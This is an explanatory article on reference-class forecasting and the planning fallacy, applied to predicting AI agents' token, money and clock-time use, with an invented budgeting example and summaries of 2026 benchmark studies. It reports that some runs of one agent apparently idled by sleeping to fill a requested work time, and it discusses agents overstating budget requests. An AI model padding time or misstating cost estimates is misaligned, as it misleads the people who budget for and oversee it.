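# Reference-class forecasting and the outside view for estimating what an AI agent's task will cost

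## The outside view, and what an agent's run costs

Reference-class forecasting uses the record of similar tasks to predict how long a new task will take or what it will cost. The forecaster looks first at how those tasks turned out and only then, if at all, at the plan for the new one. The method grew out of psychological research in the 1970s on why experts' predictions go wrong, and planners of railways and tunnels later adopted it. It also suits AI agents, programs that work through a task largely by themselves, because they now use enough computing time and money that someone has to decide how much each task should get.

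The standard illustration is a project that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. The team included experienced teachers, some of his students and Seymour Fox, a university dean who specialised in curriculum development. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and run a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long they would need to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and clustered around two.

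Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox could think of quite a few, and about 40% of them had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had taken between seven and ten years. Kahneman asked how the present team compared, and Fox rated it slightly below average. The team carried on anyway. The book took eight more years, and by then the ministry's enthusiasm had faded and the book never went into use.

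Fox already knew how other teams had fared, but the estimate he wrote down was in the same optimistic range as everyone else's. He had never connected that knowledge with his expectations for this team until Kahneman asked his question.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of answering. An *inside view* is a forecast built from the details and plan of the task itself. The team took this view when it reasoned from how many chapters it meant to write and how long the first two had taken. An *outside view* is a forecast built from how similar past tasks turned out. Those past cases are the *reference class*, which in this story was the curriculum teams Fox could remember.

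Kahneman and Tversky drew the distinction between the inside and outside views before it had those names. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they separated "singular" information, the facts of the case, from "distributional" information, the spread of outcomes in similar cases. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of novels in general are distributional. They thought people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and attributed the planning fallacy to this habit. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate what one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks took longer.

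A plan misleads partly because it describes what happens if nothing goes wrong. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and no bad weather interrupts the work. Each disturbance is unlikely, but there are many of them. With ten independent hazards, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies delayed Kahneman's team for years, and nobody could have put them in a schedule. An outside view needs no list of hazards, because the earlier teams' completion times already include the delays they had.

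The story is weak evidence because it covers one project, told by a participant, and Fox's survey consisted of cases he happened to remember. Kahneman calls the close match between forecast and outcome "surely a fluke". He makes the more modest claim that forecasters can use a sensible reference class to find roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes to discover that the plan-based forecast is far off.

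Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) turns the idea into a three-step procedure in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within that distribution. This yields what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the forecast one would make knowing only what category the case belongs to. For example, the baseline prediction for the height of a woman in New York is the average height of women in New York. The forecaster then adjusts the baseline for details of the case, and should guess higher after learning that the woman's son plays center for his school's basketball team.

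### What an agent does in a run

A language model by itself reads and produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it, called the *harness*, lets it act by giving it tools, feeding back the results and carrying the conversation from step to step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most coding agents work similarly.

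The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the agent's working folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call. A *run* is one attempt at a task, from the request until that final message or an interruption. It can contain hundreds of tool calls.

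The model handles all this text as *tokens*, units that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers bill by the token and charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes.

Most of the bill comes from reading, and the reason lies in how the loop works. In Codex each query to the model stands alone: nothing carries over from the one before, so the harness has to send the entire conversation again every time, with the latest tool output added at the end. Suppose the first prompt is *S* tokens long and each step adds *d* tokens. Step *k* then reads *S* + (*k* − 1)*d* tokens, and a run of *n* steps reads

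*nS* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Take made-up but plausible values, a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more at each step. Thirty steps read 1.17 million tokens, although the conversation at the thirtieth step is only 68,000 tokens long. Sixty steps read 4.14 million. The agent has done twice as many things and read three and a half times as much. If the model itself wrote 300 of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds, the thirty-step run has about 130 input tokens for every output token.

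In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) examined 3.1 million agent calls by engineers at the software company JetBrains. They found that the median call sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it received, and that most of the tokens sent were context the model had already seen.

Caching and compaction slow this growth. With caching, the provider keeps the work it did on the earlier part of a prompt and charges much less for reading that part again. According to Bolin, the computation then grows roughly linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. But the discount applies only where the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did, so changing the model or the tool list mid-run can lose it. Compaction is needed because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). When the conversation passes a set length,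 the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The formula above therefore overstates how much text the model reads in very long runs.

Input is still the largest expense. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) broke down the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 programming problems. Re-reading cached context was the largest expense in every phase of the work. An output token costs many times as much as a cached one, but the volume of cached tokens outweighed their lower price.

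The total is hard to forecast because it depends mostly on how many steps the agent takes and how much text its tools return, and neither is known when the plan is made. A problem also costs more the later in the run it occurs. With the same made-up values, the agent reads 0.58 million tokens in its first twenty steps. If a test fails at step thirty and the agent needs another twenty steps to fix the problem, it reads 1.78 million tokens in those twenty. The failed test is an unforeseen setback, as illness and bureaucracy were for the curriculum team.

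### Tokens, clock time and money

A run uses tokens (a rough measure of computing work), elapsed time and money, and a budget might limit any of these. They usually rise together. At JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues ranked engineers by tokens and by the company's internal cost unit, and the rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97).

A single run's token count, bill and clock time don't always rise together. Because of caching alone, two runs with the same token total may have quite different bills. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. Slow tests and loading web pages can take hours without adding many tokens.

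The harness affects all three. An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the same one-sentence request, for a program that makes retro video games, to a single agent and to a harness in which one agent planned, another built and another tested. The fuller harness cost more than 20 times as much, but only it produced a playable game. Forecasting the cost of one set-up from the records of the other would have given an estimate wrong by a factor of more than 20, even though the model and the request were the same. In the same engineer's work on web design, where a testing agent clicked through live pages before grading them, full runs took up to four hours.

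The usual way to control an agent's use of tokens, time or money is a *cap*, a limit at which something outside the agent stops the run. Past runs can show where to set it. The 80th *percentile* of a set of runs is the amount that 80% of them did not exceed. A cap set there would have stopped about one past run in five, and it will stop about one new run in five if new runs resemble the old ones. The *median* is the 50th percentile, with half the runs below it and half above. A few runs that use far more than the rest hardly move the median, but they pull up the mean, which is the total divided by the number of runs.

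### The payments task

The following example and its figures are invented. A coding agent must change how a payments program stores dates. It estimates that the task will take 4.0 million tokens and describes the task as unusual. Whoever sets the budget can check the run logs, which record 200 earlier code changes completed by the same model in the same harness. Twelve of those changes altered stored data, as this task presumably must, since the program's existing records contain dates in the old form.

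| Invented figure | Million tokens |
|---|---|
| Agent's estimate for the payments task | 4.0 |
| 200 completed code-change runs, median | 1.2 |
| The same 200 runs, mean | 1.5 |
| The same 200 runs, 80th percentile | 2.2 |
| The same 200 runs, 90th percentile | 3.0 |
| 12 runs that altered stored data, mean | 2.8 |
| The same 12 runs, largest | 4.6 |
| Agent's own estimates for the 200 runs, mean | 1.1 |

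The 4.0 million figure is the inside view. It looks excessive against the full set of 200 runs, because it is more than three times the median and a third above 3.0 million, the level that nine in ten runs stayed within. A cap at the median would have stopped 100 of those runs, a cap at 2.2 million would have stopped 40, and a cap at 3.0 million would have stopped 20.

The request looks less strange next to the twelve runs that altered stored data. Those runs used about twice as much on average as the other 188, and at least one used more than the agent is now asking for. But with only twelve runs, adding or removing one high-usage run would noticeably shift the average, and an 80th or 90th percentile would be little better than a guess.

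The agent has tended to underestimate its token use. Its estimates for the 200 runs averaged 1.1 million tokens, while the runs averaged 1.5 million. The curriculum team also underestimated, but its estimate of two years was far below what the record suggested, while the agent's current request for 4.0 million tokens is far above. The high request could be a sign that the agent has noticed something real about the payments program. Given its habit of underestimating, one could also conclude that even 4.0 million will fall short.

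Its remark that the task is unusual might be true, but a forecaster should expect to hear that about any task. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency among decision makers to treat their problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. The record also has a gap, since all 200 runs in it reached the end. Fox's seven to ten years likewise described only the teams that finished, and a separate figure, 40%, accounted for those that gave up. The payments logs as given contain no figure for the share of runs that were abandoned.

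A cap that is too low may stop the agent with the program half converted and the tokens already used, while one that is too high lets a stuck agent keep re-reading its own conversation at the owner's expense. Someone has to choose the cap before the run starts. It could be 1.2 million tokens, which is what the median run used; 2.2 or 3.0 million, which would have covered most runs; 2.8 million, the average for the data-altering runs; 4.6 million, which the largest data-altering run used; or 4.0 million, which the agent asked for.

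## Why people underestimate their own tasks

Someone who commits the planning fallacy expects a task to go to plan despite believing that similar tasks have usually overrun. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes academics who carry a full briefcase home every Friday, intending to finish all the work in it, although they know they have never got past the first job or two on earlier weekends.

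People commit the planning fallacy when they underestimate a task despite knowing that similar tasks usually take longer than expected. Someone who doesn't know this has simply guessed badly. *Backward planning*, a paper on how people predict completion times, likewise separates a plain underestimation bias from the planning fallacy. The fallacy also differs from general optimism, because people who commit it can be quite gloomy about such tasks as a whole. When Buehler and colleagues surveyed a class, the students reported finishing about two thirds of their past projects later than they had expected. People who commit the fallacy aren't lying, since they believe their forecasts. In a passage that Conversable Economist's *The Planning Fallacy or How I Ever Get Anything Done* (2021) reprints, Kahneman and Tversky allowed that wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, but pointed out that people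 often underestimate even when they face a penalty for it.

These distinctions matter to whoever sets a budget. A bad guesser needs to see the record of similar tasks. A liar may already know the record and misstate the cost anyway. Someone subject to the planning fallacy also knows the record and is honest, but forecasts as if the record did not apply to the current task.

### Five studies of students

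Buehler and colleagues ran five studies, all with psychology students. For the first, they telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished within the two semesters of record-keeping had forecast 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The other four still hadn't finished, so the real gap was larger. Fewer than a third of the students met their own date. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. That forecast averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met that date.

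The forecasts were far too short, but students who forecast later dates did tend to finish later. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Someone who knew that such students took about 64% longer than they forecast could lengthen every forecast by that much and still tell whose thesis was likely to take longest.

A thesis is an unusual piece of work, and the students might have named hopeful dates to make a good impression. To address both doubts, Buehler and colleagues ran a second study, in which they asked 104 students to name a piece of schoolwork and a private task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. The researchers told some students that their forecasts would be checked against the results, but those students were just as optimistic as the rest. Schoolwork took 10.7 days against a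 forecast of 5.8, and private tasks took 9.2 against 5.0. On average, the students felt 74% certain of finishing their schoolwork on time, but 37% of them did.

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say every thought aloud as they predicted when they would finish a school project. Raters then sorted the thoughts on the 67 audible recordings. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project, 3% were about things that might go wrong, and 7% were about past experience, nearly all of it past success.

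The students had not forgotten their failures. When the researchers asked for a project that had run late, most could name one, but they blamed it on causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness. An explanation like that takes the case out of the record. If the in-laws' visit ruined last weekend's work and they are not coming this weekend, last weekend no longer counts. (The students chose which failure to describe, so they may have picked ones that really were exceptional.)

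In the fourth study, the researchers tried to change the forecasts. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group only made a forecast. A second group, before forecasting, described how long before the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they left their usual margin before this deadline and described how that might happen, based on their past experience.

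In the fifth study, 123 other students acted as observers. Each observer predicted the completion time of one member of the unprompted group, after seeing that person's own forecast along with their thoughts about the task, their past completion times, or both.

| | Forecast (days) | Actual (days) | Average error in either direction (days) | Finished by the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
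| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Observers, forecasting for the unprompted group | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |

Recalling the past did almost nothing by itself. Students wrote down that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, then forecast dates that were too early. Linking the past to the present task removed the optimism, but the average error stayed the same size because forecasts were too long about as often as they were too short. This link still helps someone setting a cap, because it doubled the share of students who kept within their own forecast, but it would not help anyone predict which student would take longest.

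The experiment also leaves open whether recalling past cases caused the effect. No group wrote a pessimistic scenario without first recalling its past, so pessimism alone might have been enough. The past the students remembered was a poor guide to this task. Had they all expected to finish their usual 1.3 days before the deadline, they would have forecast 5.7 days for the one-week deadline and 12.7 for the two-week one. They actually took 4.3 and 9.1. Buehler and colleagues could not explain the difference, but an hour-long tutorial may not belong in the same reference class as the assignments the students had in mind.

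The observers made the opposite error, overestimating the completion time by 1.7 days on average. Even those who saw only the other person's thoughts and plans forecast 8.0 days. They were about four times as likely as the people doing the task to mention possible obstacles, so some of their caution came from being observers and not from the record. Buehler and colleagues do not expect observers always to be too cautious. These observers relied on past completion times, and the tutorial happened to take less time than past tasks had. If a task took longer than past ones, relying on those times would make the forecasts too short.

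It is less clear how far this extends beyond students and their assignments. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* compares two sets of project data and finds little or no planning fallacy in one of them, for cost or duration. Roy and Christenfeld's *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (2008) covers tasks of one to fifteen minutes and finds that people overestimated those under two minutes and underestimated the longer ones. *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's book on project planning and everyday life, describes underestimation as frequent and examines when and why it happens.

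The evidence for remedies is weaker than the evidence for the bias. Buehler and colleagues found the optimism in four groups of students, but only one experiment removed it by having students consider their past experience, and only 40 people were in the group given this remedy. A 2004 experiment reported that students overcame the planning fallacy by listing reasons why they might do badly in a coming exam, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce the result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*.

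### Ignoring the past or misremembering it

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people neglect the record they have. The think-aloud recordings fit this explanation, and so does the finding that recalling past cases does not by itself correct the estimate. If the explanation is right, forecasters have to start from past cases, not just have them at hand.

In 2005, the psychologists Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed a different explanation, that people do consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found similar errors whether people estimated how long a task had taken or how long it would take. More experience with the task, or a longer delay before estimating, affected both estimates in the same way. The underestimation disappeared when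 the task was new. The neglect account doesn't easily explain that last result, because a person with no past cases has only a plan to reason from and ought to be at least as optimistic as anyone else.

If bad memory is the cause, written records should help. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) reports three experiments that tested this. College students counted paper in one and wrote essays in another, and before forecasting they were told how long a similar task had actually taken them. In the third, people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades were told how long the task took others on average. Forecasts became more accurate in all three experiments. By contrast, when Buehler's students relied on their recollections, their forecasts were no longer optimistic but were no more accurate.

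But memory cannot be the whole explanation. The thesis students were attempting something much larger than their earlier coursework, so if memory were the cause, they should have had little bias, yet they underestimated their completion time by more than three weeks. The tutorial students remembered finishing past work closer to the deadline than they did this time, but the unprompted ones still predicted too early a date.

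The two groups of researchers may also disagree because they measured different things. Roy and colleagues studied how long a task takes once someone starts it. Buehler and colleagues asked students for a completion date, which also depends on when the student starts, and most students took several days to finish their one-hour tutorial. An agent's token use resembles working time because it begins only when the run does. The argument for using measured records therefore applies to agents more directly than the evidence from students who put things off.

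### Estimates that win approval

Both explanations assume that forecasters are trying to be right, but *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) argues that on large projects they often are not. It calls this *strategic misrepresentation*, which means deliberately and systematically misstating information to gain an advantage, as when planners understate costs and overstate benefits to get a project funded. A consultant told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Martin Wachs, a pioneer of research on transport forecasts, reviewed more than 25 years of scholarship and saw growing evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. He noted that the firms making the forecasts often benefit if the project goes ahead.

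In 2003 Flyvbjerg debated with Kahneman and Dan Lovallo in the *Harvard Business Review* whether overruns come mainly from optimism or from deception. He and his colleagues had rejected optimism as the main cause because overruns had persisted for so long, and honest experts should have learned from them. Kahneman and Lovallo replied that people don't always learn from such experience, and Buehler's students, who explained away their failures, support that reply. After further discussions, Flyvbjerg and Kahneman agreed that both causes contribute, and that deception matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise. Buehler's students had no funding to win, so honest error is a much more likely explanation for their forecasts.

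Better records do not prevent deliberate misstatement, because the forecaster already knows the figure is wrong. The person approving the budget needs either an estimate from someone with no stake in the answer or a penalty for misstatement. Incentives can also push a figure up. If a run is already approved and the request only sets its cap, the requester loses little by asking for more and lowers the risk that the run stops early.

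Tasks can overrun even when estimates are honest and right on average, if people approve only the tasks with low estimates. Suppose 100 tasks each need 2.0 million tokens, and an estimator puts half of them at 1.5 million and half at 2.5 million. If someone approves only the tasks estimated below 2.0 million, all 50 of them overrun by a third. The other 50 never run, so nobody discovers that their estimates were too high.

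Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove that this happens under very general conditions. In their model *X* is a project's actual payoff and *Y* is the forecast of it. Across all candidate projects the forecasts are right on average, so E(*Y* − *X*) = 0. A project becomes more likely to go ahead the further *Y* lies above some threshold, though other influences may also affect the decision. Among the projects that do go ahead,

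E(*Y* − *X* | project goes ahead) > 0,

which means that they pay off less than forecast on average. A stricter threshold makes the disappointment larger, because a project then needs a bigger error in its favour to pass. Cost estimates behave the same way with the sign reversed. Using data on 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments, Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated a planner who picks the 100 that look best, and found that plausible errors in the estimates could produce large overruns. Choosing by estimate was still much better than choosing at random.

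Eliasson and Fosgerau's proof weakens Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors would scatter more evenly around zero. Honest errors may do so across all candidate projects, but not among the approved ones, which are the only ones with final costs. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception occurs but argue that an average overrun does not prove it. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, nevertheless name behavioral bias as the root cause. They measure overruns against the budget at the time of the decision to build, which is the estimate that selection would distort. Selection and deception can also reinforce each other. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, argues that when planners rarely reverse an early approval, people who want a project have more reason to understate its cost at the start.

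Selection cannot explain the tutorial results, because everyone in that study had the same assignment. But it may have enlarged the gap in Buehler's second study, where students picked tasks they expected to finish within a week.

Adding the same percentage to every estimate does not remove the selection effect either. It leaves the ranking unchanged, so if the number of approvals is fixed, the same tasks go ahead. It does make the total cost easier to predict. But finding out whether an estimator is biased in the first place requires the actual costs of tasks that went ahead regardless of their estimates.

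The 200 completed runs in the payments logs used about 1.36 times as many tokens in total as the agent had estimated. If the agent habitually underestimates by that factor, the task for which it requested 4.0 million tokens will probably need about 5.5 million. But the same gap could arise from estimates that were right on average if someone had been rejecting tasks with higher estimates. In that case, raising 4.0 million to 5.5 million would be a mistake. The logs cover only tasks that went ahead, so nobody can tell from them which explanation is correct.

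## How well AI agents predict their own tokens and time

Benchmark experiments avoid the selection problem in the payments logs because researchers run every task in a fixed set, whatever the agent forecast. In four papers from 2026 that report such experiments, agents mostly underestimated how many tokens they would use, much as students underestimate how many days their own work will take. The agents mostly overestimated clock time.

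### How much token use varies

Bai and colleagues gave eight models the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects with tests that check each fix. Each model used the same harness and attempted every problem four times.

At the extreme, some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. When the same model repeated a problem, its most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest, on average. Even this twofold difference limits how accurate any forecast can be. If four runs are spread evenly between 1.0 and 2.0 million tokens, a forecast equal to their exact average will be off by half a million tokens for the smallest and largest runs.

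Token use differed much more between problems. The problem that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, and problems with high token use also varied most from run to run. A fixed token margin that suits a task with low token use will therefore be too small for one with high use.

Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second-cheapest of a model's four runs and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, and a forecast that assumes success leaves out these extra tokens. The difference was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

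Human judgments of difficulty only roughly predicted token use. Experts had sorted the problems by how long a professional developer would need. Bai and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.32 between this ordering and token use, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour, and about 11% of those rated over an hour used fewer than the average problem rated under 15 minutes. The experts were judging human working time in broad bands, so they might have done better if asked about tokens.

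### Token forecasts before a run

Bai and colleagues tested the agents' own forecasts using the same models and harness, but told the agent to estimate how many tokens the problem would take without fixing it. The agent could read the code and run existing tests before estimating input and output tokens separately. The instructions included one worked example written by a person. Each model made three forecasts per problem.

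Every model's forecasts were mostly too low. The shortfall was largest for input tokens, where the forecasts stayed within a narrow range even as actual use rose into the millions. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Input tokens, which make up most of the bill, were harder to predict than output tokens for every model except Kimi-K2, whose correlation for input tokens was 0.38.

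With a correlation of 0.39 between forecast and actual token use, a straight-line correction of the forecasts would account for about 15% of the variation in token use (0.39²). The thesis students' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77, which made them a much better guide to who would take longest. Scaling an agent's token forecasts would correct the average but do little to identify which task will be expensive. Bai and colleagues think the forecasts might still be good enough to flag likely expensive tasks for a person to approve.

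Forecasting a task's cost takes an agent run, which also uses tokens. The forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task for GPT-5.2 and 32% as much for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, it cost more than twice as much as the task, and their forecasts were not the best.

Removing the worked example from the prompt made the forecasts worse for the two models that could still give them. The example gave a figure of about 1.27 million tokens for fixing a bug in a large program, and Bai and colleagues repeated the test without it to check whether agents were staying close to that figure on problems that needed far more. Most models then failed to follow the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still produced estimates, but these were even further below actual use, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

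### Token forecasts during a run

An agent might forecast better once it has seen how the work is going. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recorded runs. The agent first does the whole task while the researchers log what each turn uses. They then show the same model the record up to the first turn, the second turn and so on, with a summary of its usage so far, and ask each time how much more it will need. The model outputs a low and a high figure, or "impossible" if it predicts that the run can no longer succeed within its budget. Because the model makes these forecasts after the run, they don't add to the run's usage.

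Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that need several searches to answer, SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse business. The warehouse budgets are in dollars, simulated weeks and storage space instead of tokens, and the simulated weeks are unrelated to how long the agent runs.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the forecast ranges were too low more often than too high at every stage of the run. Weaker models' forecasts were more optimistic than those of stronger models. Some of this optimism may come from runs that ended in failure, because the count covers every forecast and a model that wrongly predicts it will finish soon will guess low.

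Most forecast ranges missed the actual outcome. On successful SWE-bench runs, coverage (the share of actual outcomes that fell inside the forecast range) went from 6.5% for Qwen3-235B to 44.3% for GPT-5.2. The highest coverage in any environment was 50.2%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse. Models that were better at the tasks did not always make better forecasts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most SWE-bench problems, but GPT-5.2's ranges contained the actual outcome more often.

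Training helped, but how much depended on the task. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on an easy version of the puzzle, first with correct answers to imitate and then with rewards for narrow ranges that contained the true figure. Its coverage rose from 10.5% to 47%. That result comes from one small model on one puzzle, although the paper's abstract presents it as a ceiling. The same two-stage training gave 56.7% on the search questions, 78.5% for costs in the warehouse and 0% on SWE-bench.

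Coverage also depends on how wide a range the model gives. When Lin and colleagues trained the puzzle model to give much wider ranges, coverage passed 90%, but the midpoints were off by 170%. The instructions called for a range as narrow as possible and set no coverage target, so 47% coverage should not be read as missing a target of 80% or 90%.

The warehouse allows a comparison with simple arithmetic. If the business has used *C* dollars in the first *k* of *T* turns, and carries on at the same rate, it will need another

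(*C*/*k*) · *T* − *C*

dollars. The models mostly beat this formula for storage space, especially early on, but for dollars the formula was often as good. It works only because the number of turns is fixed in advance. A coding agent does not know its *T*.

The models were also slow to predict failure. On failed runs, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after the agent had used 60% of its budget, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the first prediction of "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have stopped some runs that would have succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench. They were close to zero on the search questions,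 because most runs ended before a warning could help.

### Clock time

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a document, and then timed them. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both models forecast tens of seconds to minutes for tasks that took a few seconds. The four- to sevenfold overestimate reported in the abstract applies only to these two OpenAI models. The median forecast was 0.55 times the actual time for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B, both small open models, and neither model's forecasts correlated significantly with the actual times.

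Ranking tasks by duration was difficult too. Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs in which the apparently harder task finished sooner. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it judged duration by difficulty.

Garikaparthi also set six longer tasks that needed tools, such as building a landing page. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds but had forecast 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o overestimated two runs of about ten seconds by factors of 11 and 15. Its other four runs lasted 609 to 616 seconds, and its forecasts for three of them were too low. Because those four times are so close, a time limit may have cut the runs off, in which case nobody knows how long they needed.

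Most of these tasks took under two minutes, and the models are now old. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to research projects. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex. Each agent forecast how many minutes it would need for a task, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

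| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Median actual time (minutes) | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Average of forecast ÷ actual time | 1.3 | about 3 | 1.4 |
| Typical miss in either direction | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |

The last two rows are geometric means, which treat doubling and halving as errors of the same size. If an agent forecasts twice the actual time for one task and half the actual time for another, its average ratio is 1 but its typical miss is a factor of 2.

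Much of Sol's error is a steady overestimate, so dividing its forecasts by three would clearly help. Fable's and Astra's forecasts are only about a third too high on average, but they typically miss by a factor of almost three. Most of their error is scatter, which dividing by a fixed number can't remove. All three agents do give higher forecasts for longer tasks. When a task takes ten times as long, Fable's and Sol's forecasts are about eight times as high, and Astra's are about thirteen times as high.

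In a separate experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the same agents how long to work. An agent could return early if it thought it had finished, and it could keep working past the requested time. The researchers ended any run that reached twice the longest time they requested for that task, but the agents did not know about this limit. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, Sol 39% and Fable 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time.

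Astra's runs typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, while its forecasts missed by a factor of 2.9. An agent can keep to a requested time by checking a clock, but a clock does not help it forecast how much work a task contains. An agent can also fill the time without working. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then told the computer to sleep. Requesting the longest times rather than the shortest improved the score on only about a quarter of tasks. Because the agents had been told to fill the time, the experiment does not show whether they could fit their work within a time limit.

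### Possible explanations

A model trained on text written by people, which contains a great deal about how long people take to do things, may forecast human durations. These would be too long wherever the agent works faster than a person. The forecasts of minutes for tasks that took seconds fit this explanation, as does a test in which Garikaparthi varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering. Its median forecast was 7.8 times the actual time at minimal effort and 3.8 times at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the longer reasoning, which brought the actual times closer to a human scale.

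If agents' forecasts start from a fixed idea of how long tasks take, whether they are too high or too low depends on how fast the agent works. An early experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko seems to fit this pattern. Two older agents had to recreate programs from scratch, and both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecasts were about four times too high.

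However, agents do not simply repeat human figures. In 4,100 text-only sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied whose time they asked agents to forecast. Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long. For recreating LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person. This experiment cannot rule out that agents start from a human figure and reduce it too little. None of the four papers varied the training text, so its role remains a conjecture.

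An agent might count each piece of text once and overlook that the model reads it again at every later step. Unlike human durations, this mistake could explain why token forecasts are too low. In the made-up thirty-step run from the first section, it would make the forecast about 17 times too low. Bai and colleagues found that input forecasts were especially low, as one would expect from this mistake.

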